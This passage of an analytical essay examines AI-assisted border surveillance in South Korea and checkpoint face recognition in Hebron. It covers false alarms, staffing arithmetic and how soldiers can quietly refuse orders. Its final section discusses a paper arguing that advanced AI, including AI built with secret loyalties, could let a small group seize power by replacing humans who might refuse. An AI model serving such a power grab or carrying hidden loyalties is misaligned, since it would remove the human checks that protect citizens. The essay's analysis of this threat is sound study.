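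Soldiers sometimes misidentify a person they are looking straight at. When the defector went back through the drain in July 2020, military equipment filmed him seven times, but sentries took him for debris floating in the river, according to Yang in *Captured 7 Times on Military Surveillance Equipment During Defection to North Korea*. On the coast, the pictures can be even harder to interpret. Asia Economy's *24-Hour Ironclad Surveillance Integrated with AI* describes a control room where the radar showed more than 100 dots. AI software tracked them, but soldiers had to decide which were boats and which were waves, birds or dolphins.

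### What the army has installed since

The army's main answer to false alarms has been software that can tell a person from an animal. Unlike reprimanding operators, this could improve on a simple motion alarm by cutting false alarms without missing more people. But if the software is set badly, it can also discard real alarms. In the sector with ten false alarms a day, software that removed 95% of them would leave the operator with one every two days, but if it also discarded 5% of real alarms, the operator would no longer be alerted to one in 20 of the people the motion alarm detected.

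After the 2020 climb the army added a video server with detection software, along with equipment for seeing through fog. It then planned to try AI surveillance in the parts of the 22nd Division's sector where people had got through, and to extend it to the whole division in 2022. A military official told Yang in 2021 that no officer there understood what the AI equipment was or how it worked. If the official was right, that is a serious problem for soldiers who have to decide when to believe an alarm.

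The next project began in 2022. In November 2023 the arms procurement agency, DAPA, signed a contract with the security company S-1 for a system that uses AI to detect people and animals and sees better in bad weather, according to The Korea Times (2024). DAPA expected the system to keep false alarms to a minimum. Yang names S-1 as a supplier of the original system, whose suppliers all failed their first evaluation.

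Janes reports that the army finished installing a set of new thermal cameras in December 2024. DAPA, which bought the cameras, says they work well by day, by night and in poor weather, and have reduced the weaknesses that false alarms and ageing cameras caused. It gives no false-alarm rate to compare with the 320 a day from 2020, and it declined to give Janes more information. Janes thought it very likely that other units would get similar cameras in a wider upgrade.

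In 2021 Janes described a robot camera that runs on a rail at 5 metres per second. At that speed it could cover a kilometre of fence in 200 seconds and show an operator what had set off an alarm before any team could walk there. The army planned to deploy it that year and take it into regular service only if it met the requirements. After the January 2022 crossing, the defence ministry also announced radar and sound sensors, first for one division and later for all guard outposts, according to Aju Daily.

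The army handled a crossing in July 2025 much better. Surveillance equipment detected a North Korean civilian between 3 and 4 a.m. near a shallow stream inside the DMZ. He kept still for most of the day, and thick forest made him hard to follow at times, but soldiers guided him out in a 20-hour operation, DW reported. The soldiers recognised that he was a person and kept track of him. They also had plenty of time, because he was moving south slowly and wanted South Korean soldiers to find him, whereas a man running north from the fence would be harder to stop.

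### Fewer soldiers by 2040

South Korea's army is short of young men. The country's active forces fell from about 560,000 in 2019 to 450,000 in July 2025, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). The number of conscripts, 220,000 in 2025, could drop to around 160,000 in the coming years, according to The Korea Times' *Defense minister pushes military overhaul to address troop shortage* (2026).

In April 2026 the defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, said that AI surveillance would let the army cut its front-line guards from 22,000 to about 6,000. He soon added that this was a goal for 2040, to be reached in phases, as TASS's *South Korea to pivot to AI border surveillance amid baby shortage* reported. The ministry also wants more mobile response units. It will need them because, as the attack on the Gaza fence showed, an alarm is of little use without soldiers ready to respond.

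Yang recalls that the ministry made a similar promise about the first scientific guard system, presenting it as able to defend the front line with fewer troops. A Korean research article, *A development direction for scientific guard systems*, concluded that the system had replaced few soldiers, and pointed to poor performance, frequent breakdowns and negligent guards. Between September 2015 and August 2020, the army recorded 2,749 faults and errors, or about 1.5 a day.

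A shortage of computing power may be another obstacle, but it alone is a poor reason to think the border plan will fail. The military estimates that it needs about 50,000 graphics processors, the chips that run AI software, and has around 500, according to Asia Economy's *Only 1% of Needed GPUs Secured, No Place to Store Them*. It also lacks the space, electricity and cooling for many more, and security rules keep it from using commercial cloud services. But the 50,000 seems to cover the military's AI plans in general. Software that detects people in camera images needs far fewer processors and can run on a server at the outpost.

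The arrangements for guarding the fence will change sooner. The brigades of a front-line division now take turns guarding it, but from 1 October 2027 the 5th and 22nd Divisions are due to have units that do only this work, according to Hwang (2026), in *Army plans new GOP security units as border surveillance shifts toward AI*. The army will assess these units before it forms larger brigades for the same purpose. Soldiers who stay in one place could learn which stretch of wire rattles in a west wind and where deer come through, but they could also get used to dismissing alarms there.

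In March 2026 officials described a pilot project to rebuild DMZ guard posts that South Korea had demolished under a 2018 agreement with the North. The new posts would have drones and remote weapon stations, according to Asia Economy's *Accelerated Restoration of Demolished GPs*.

Patrol robots are only a proposal. On 21 September 2026 a North Korean mine injured three South Korean soldiers during an operation near the Military Demarcation Line. The army's chief of staff, General Kim Kyu-ha, then told the American commander in Korea that robots and drones should go in instead of soldiers, according to *Army chief proposes deploying robots in DMZ in talks with Brunson* (Bahk, 2026). The two agreed that the machines would need thorough testing first. Kim acknowledged gaps in the technology and warned that a robot could accidentally cross the line and cause an incident with the North.

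## How many people the systems need, and what those people can refuse

South Korea plans to cut its front-line guards from 22,000 to about 6,000 by 2040. This target is the clearest public figure for how many soldiers any of these systems might save. For Hebron, the closest figure is the number of checkpoints, which has risen.

### More checkpoints in Hebron

OCHA's *The isolation of Palestinians in the Israeli-controlled area of Hebron city continues* (2017) counted 18 permanently staffed checkpoints in H2. B'Tselem (2018) counted 20, and OCHA's *Dignity denied* counted 21 in 2019. OCHA (2023) reported 28 by early 2023, many of them with face recognition. By December 2025 there were 34, or 62% more than in 2019.

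(The facial recognition that Amnesty International attributed to six of the checkpoints in the 2019 count doesn't appear in OCHA's own text.)

No public figure shows how many soldiers work a shift at any of the checkpoints, and the number of checkpoints is a poor substitute. If the total number of soldiers had stayed level since 2019, the average checkpoint would now have 38% fewer, but no public evidence points to a cut of that size. The cameras probably didn't cause any increase in soldiers, since Israel tightened access to H2 after October 2023 and would have needed soldiers for that anyway.

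Still, the trend fits badly with the promise of total control with "minimal boots on the ground", which Goodfriend attributes to the generals promoting these systems. There are no public before-and-after figures for soldiers, response times or costs, so the army's claim that its camera network allows faster and cheaper responses can't be checked. There is also no earlier count to compare with the report of more than 1,000 soldiers protecting 800 settlers in May 2026.

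A camera at a turnstile probably saves little labour. In 2017, registered residents of Tel Rumeida and Shuhada Street had a number handwritten on the cover of their identity cards. A soldier could read it in a few seconds, so a camera could save him only about that much time. The night shifts also remain. B'Tselem described checkpoints that soldiers staffed around the clock, even though some let no Palestinians through at night. The three main checkpoints into the most restricted area now generally close for 11 hours a day, and during those hours the software has almost nobody to recognise.

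The system also created work for soldiers. Goodfriend cites a March 2022 report in Haaretz that soldiers had to add 50 Palestinians to the database every shift. If each entry took two minutes, that would take 100 minutes, or about a fifth of an eight-hour shift.

### What it takes to keep one position staffed

Keeping one soldier in a position round the clock takes three eight-hour shifts a day, or 1,095 a year. A soldier who works five days a week has 260 shifts a year and might lose 26 of them to leave, training and sickness. That leaves 234, so the position needs about 4.7 soldiers (1,095 ÷ 234). Conscripts in the field often work longer weeks, but that would lower the figure for every round-the-clock position and so hardly affect the comparison below.

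Suppose an army has four guard towers with one soldier in each, and replaces them with four remote stations watched by one operator. Somebody now has to go to the fence when the operator sees something, repair the equipment and keep the records up to date. All the inputs in the table are assumptions because neither army has published its figures.

| Arrangement | On duty | People needed |
|---|---|---|
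| **Four towers with a soldier in each** | 4, round the clock | **18.7** |
| One operator for four remote stations | 1, round the clock | 4.7 |
| Response team | 3, round the clock | 14.0 |
| A technician and someone to do enrolment | 2, day shift only | 3.1 |
| **Four remote stations in total** | | **21.8** |

The number of people needed for watching falls from about 19 to 5, but the total goes up by three.

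The response team affects the total more than any other input. If 16 stations shared the team instead of four, it would account for 3.5 people per four stations and the total would drop to 11.3, which is 40% fewer than the army would need without the systems. Keeping one more soldier on the team would take another 4.7 people. Having each operator watch eight stations instead of four would save only 2.3 people per four stations, and equipment that never broke and needed no enrolment would save 3.1. With a team of three, the systems need as many people as they replace when the team covers just over five stations.

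The comparison slightly favors the old arrangement, because it assumes that the soldiers in the towers handled everything themselves. If the army already kept the same response team behind the towers, the old arrangement needed 32.8 people and the new one needs 11 fewer.

A commander can always improve the figures by keeping the team small, as the army did with its standby unit of four at Nahal Oz.

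The Red Wolf operator at a Hebron turnstile searched people and released the gate himself, so he couldn't have watched three other checkpoints as well. Face matching made part of his job quicker but didn't remove the need for him.

### Where the Korean guards would go

South Korea's target of 6,000 is 27% of the present force of 22,000, and Financial News (2026) describes it as about one-quarter. That is close to the quarter that would remain if watching were the only work at the border and one operator replaced every four soldiers, as in the table. The match may be a coincidence, because there is no public breakdown of the 6,000 into operators, response teams and technicians, and the 22,000 presumably includes cooks and commanders.

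The Korea Times reported that the ministry also intends to hand coastal surveillance to the Coast Guard and pay private companies to guard more bases in the rear. It wants about 50,000 technical personnel across the armed forces. Replacing soldiers with coast guard officers one for one would shrink the army but not the number of people needed to watch the coast.

According to Hwang, the dedicated border units planned for October 2027 would also let combat units stationed behind the outposts train instead of taking turns guarding the fence.

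The South Korean army will probably have fewer border guards whether or not the machines work. Stars and Stripes cites a forecast that the number of eligible male conscripts could fall to 100,000 a year by 2045. A drop in the number of guards would therefore be weak evidence that software had taken over their work, because less of the work could be getting done.

If all 22,000 guards stood watch in shifts along the 250 km border, about 19 would be on duty per kilometre. With 6,000 guards, there would be five. The army sent six soldiers to check the fence after the alarm in January 2022. With 6,000 guards, a search like that would take everyone on duty along more than a kilometre of fence, which makes the planned mobile response units important.

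### Where someone can refuse, delay or look away

Soldiers can obstruct a decision without openly disobeying an order. The table lists ways they could do so at five points. Most are possibilities rather than reported cases, and it is mostly unknown whether the systems keep the records in the last column.

| Decision | Who makes it | A quiet way to refuse | What might give it away |
|---|---|---|---|
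| Setting a person's status | An official or intelligence analyst | Leaving a name off a list | A missing entry, if someone looks for it |
| Releasing a turnstile | The soldier at the screen | Letting in a man the computer doesn't know | A gate release with no phone call before it |
| Authorising fire | An officer | Asking for another look until the moment passes | A recording of the conversation |
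| Pressing the trigger | The operator | Aiming wide or reporting a fault | Video from the gun's camera |
| Making an arrest | The patrol | Arriving late | The time of arrival, which may have an innocent explanation |

People have openly refused at the first of these points. In September 2014, 43 reservists and veterans of Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, signed a public letter saying they would no longer take part in actions against Palestinians. They had worked far from any checkpoint. There seems to be no similar public account of a Red Wolf operator refusing to hold someone, or of a Gaza gun operator refusing an order to fire.

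The first sergeant who told Breaking the Silence about photographing people's faces used a milder kind of discretion, since he could meet his target of ten faces without including the shop worker or the old woman.

Soldiers' discretion often worked against residents. In May 2019 the Israeli authorities told people in H2 that visitors could enter the closed zone again, but OCHA found that soldiers let some through and turned others back. Relying on the new policy, Firas, a 24-year-old resident, hired a man to help carry furniture home. Soldiers told the man he was under arrest, then released him after 30 minutes and sent him away. They gave no reason for the arrest or for turning him away. In another case, a soldier showed a 13-year-old boy a photograph of a stone-thrower and insisted that the boy was the person in it. He kept the boy at the checkpoint for about two hours, asking him to name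 other children in photographs, until the boy's father came. Accurate face matching might have cleared the boy in seconds if the soldier had accepted the result.

Soldiers also ignore violence, and more automation at the turnstile would not have helped in a case that a Tel Rumeida resident described to OCHA. He said that when settlers attacked his family in September 2018, he called to soldiers standing nearby and they did nothing. When he picked up a stone to defend himself, one of the soldiers pointed a gun at him.

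In March 2019, a checkpoint delayed a fire crew heading to a burning house in H2 by 10 to 20 minutes. Three children aged one, two and four died in the house. The army said nobody had told the soldiers about the fire because of a miscommunication, and that it had since updated its procedures. A soldier who felt free to open the gate for a fire engine without waiting for a message might have shortened the delay.

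### One operator or six soldiers

Relying on fewer people can make it more likely that a refusal prevents a single shot. Suppose each soldier has a 20% chance of refusing a particular order to fire, and each decides independently. If the only gun is a remote one with one operator, a refusal prevents the shot one time in five. If the commander has six armed soldiers on the spot and needs just one to shoot, all six refuse only about once in 16,000 times (0.2⁶).

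Soldiers don't really decide independently. If six soldiers can see each other's faces, all of them may lower their rifles after the first one does, but an operator in a control room may have nobody to follow. A commander can also replace an operator who refuses, since the roster has nearly five people for each seat. The chance that two refuse in a row is 1 in 25.

Requiring an officer's approval as well, as the army reportedly did for the Gaza guns, lets a second person stop a shot. It may also prevent shots that no one ordered. In March 2016 a soldier at Hebron's Gilbert checkpoint killed a Palestinian who had stabbed another soldier but was already wounded and incapacitated. A military court convicted the soldier of manslaughter and sentenced him to 18 months. If he had needed clearance to fire a remote gun, he would have had to persuade an officer first.

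Remote control helps a commander much more when he would otherwise need many people to cooperate for a long time. To close all 34 permanently staffed checkpoints in H2, the army needs soldiers at every one. If a fifth of them refused, it would have to find replacements or leave some gates open. If one person in a control room could lock every turnstile, the commander would need only three willing people a day. As far as is known, the soldier at the gate still operates the button under Red Wolf. Moving that button to a control room would change who could refuse far more than improving the face-matching algorithm would.

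An army that needs only a few dozen operators can also more easily fill those posts with volunteers who don't mind the work and send reluctant soldiers elsewhere, so operators may seldom refuse to fire.

Distance may also weaken soldiers' wish to refuse. Goodfriend told AFP, in a report carried by Space War, that the army's surveillance app was "designed to reduce interaction" between soldiers and Palestinians. In the same report, the Hebron activist Issa Amro said that soldiers know he is "red" in the system before he reaches the checkpoint. A soldier who has already read that a man is a threat and who rarely talks to anyone in the queue has little reason to question that label.

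### Who reads the record

In 2014, a soldier with a printed list and a radio could let a man through without leaving a record. A computer can record the time, the face, the colour on the screen and when the soldier releases the gate. A commander could use that log to find every soldier who let someone in on a yellow screen without phoning, or every soldier who kept a schoolboy waiting for two hours. The log's effect depends on what he searches for.

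Commanders are known to have closely followed only soldiers' output, through the Blue Wolf rankings and the quota that Haaretz described. From these totals they could spot soldiers who refused to do the work, but learn little about how the others did it. Under the quota, a soldier who entered nobody in the system would stand out by the end of his shift, but one who quietly photographed the same willing shopkeeper several times might not.

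Records help residents mainly when somebody outside the army holds them. A neighbour, Imad Abu Shamsiyya, filmed the 2016 killing at Gilbert checkpoint. According to OCHA, a military watchtower and a surveillance camera facing his house went up afterwards. In January 2019 Israel ended the mandate of an international observer mission in Hebron, whose 65 monitors were the only ones allowed to go anywhere in the city on foot and by car. The army was expanding its own surveillance of the streets at around the same time.

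Logs are less useful for detecting refusal where false alarms are common. A Korean soldier who wanted to let a defector through could dismiss the alarm, and his commander would have trouble distinguishing this from the hundreds of false alarms that soldiers dismissed every day in 2020. Better sensors would produce fewer false alarms, which would make this kind of refusal easier to detect.

### The argument about human cooperation

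*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy. Until now, anyone who wanted to take power by force has needed soldiers to carry out orders and officials to run the state, and those people could refuse. If AI systems loyal to one leader could do this work, he would no longer need the consent of soldiers and officials. The paper also describes the danger that someone could build AI with secret loyalties, and that a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems.

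The deployments in Israel and Korea are relevant only to the first danger, the replacement of people who might refuse, and they involve much less capable machines than those the paper discusses. They show that an army can fairly easily hand over watching and identifying people to machines, but that much of the work still needs people. In the staffing example, the response team accounts for nearly two-thirds of the people, and in Hebron soldiers still have to search a man, arrest him or carry out a raid. A ruler who wanted to do without these people would need robots that could do the same things in a crowded street, as well as machines to repair the robots. Davidson and colleagues could fairly reply that their argument is about future AI that can do all this, so its absence today doesn't count against them.

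The small number of known refusals in Hebron is also weak evidence about whether soldiers would go along with a coup. The soldiers there police people whom many of them regard as enemies, while a coup usually requires soldiers to act against their own fellow citizens. A conscript who takes part in a night raid in Hebron might well refuse to do the same in Tel Aviv.

The biggest reduction these systems have made may be in how much the people who cooperate need to know. The soldiers with a list in 2014 at least knew they were looking for wanted men. Soldiers who see a coloured screen often see no reason for it, and a single entry from an office can reach soldiers at several checkpoints. If an official marked someone for a bad reason, such as an article that person had written, the soldiers who made the stop would probably assume it was an ordinary security matter, though some might have refused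 if they had known the reason.
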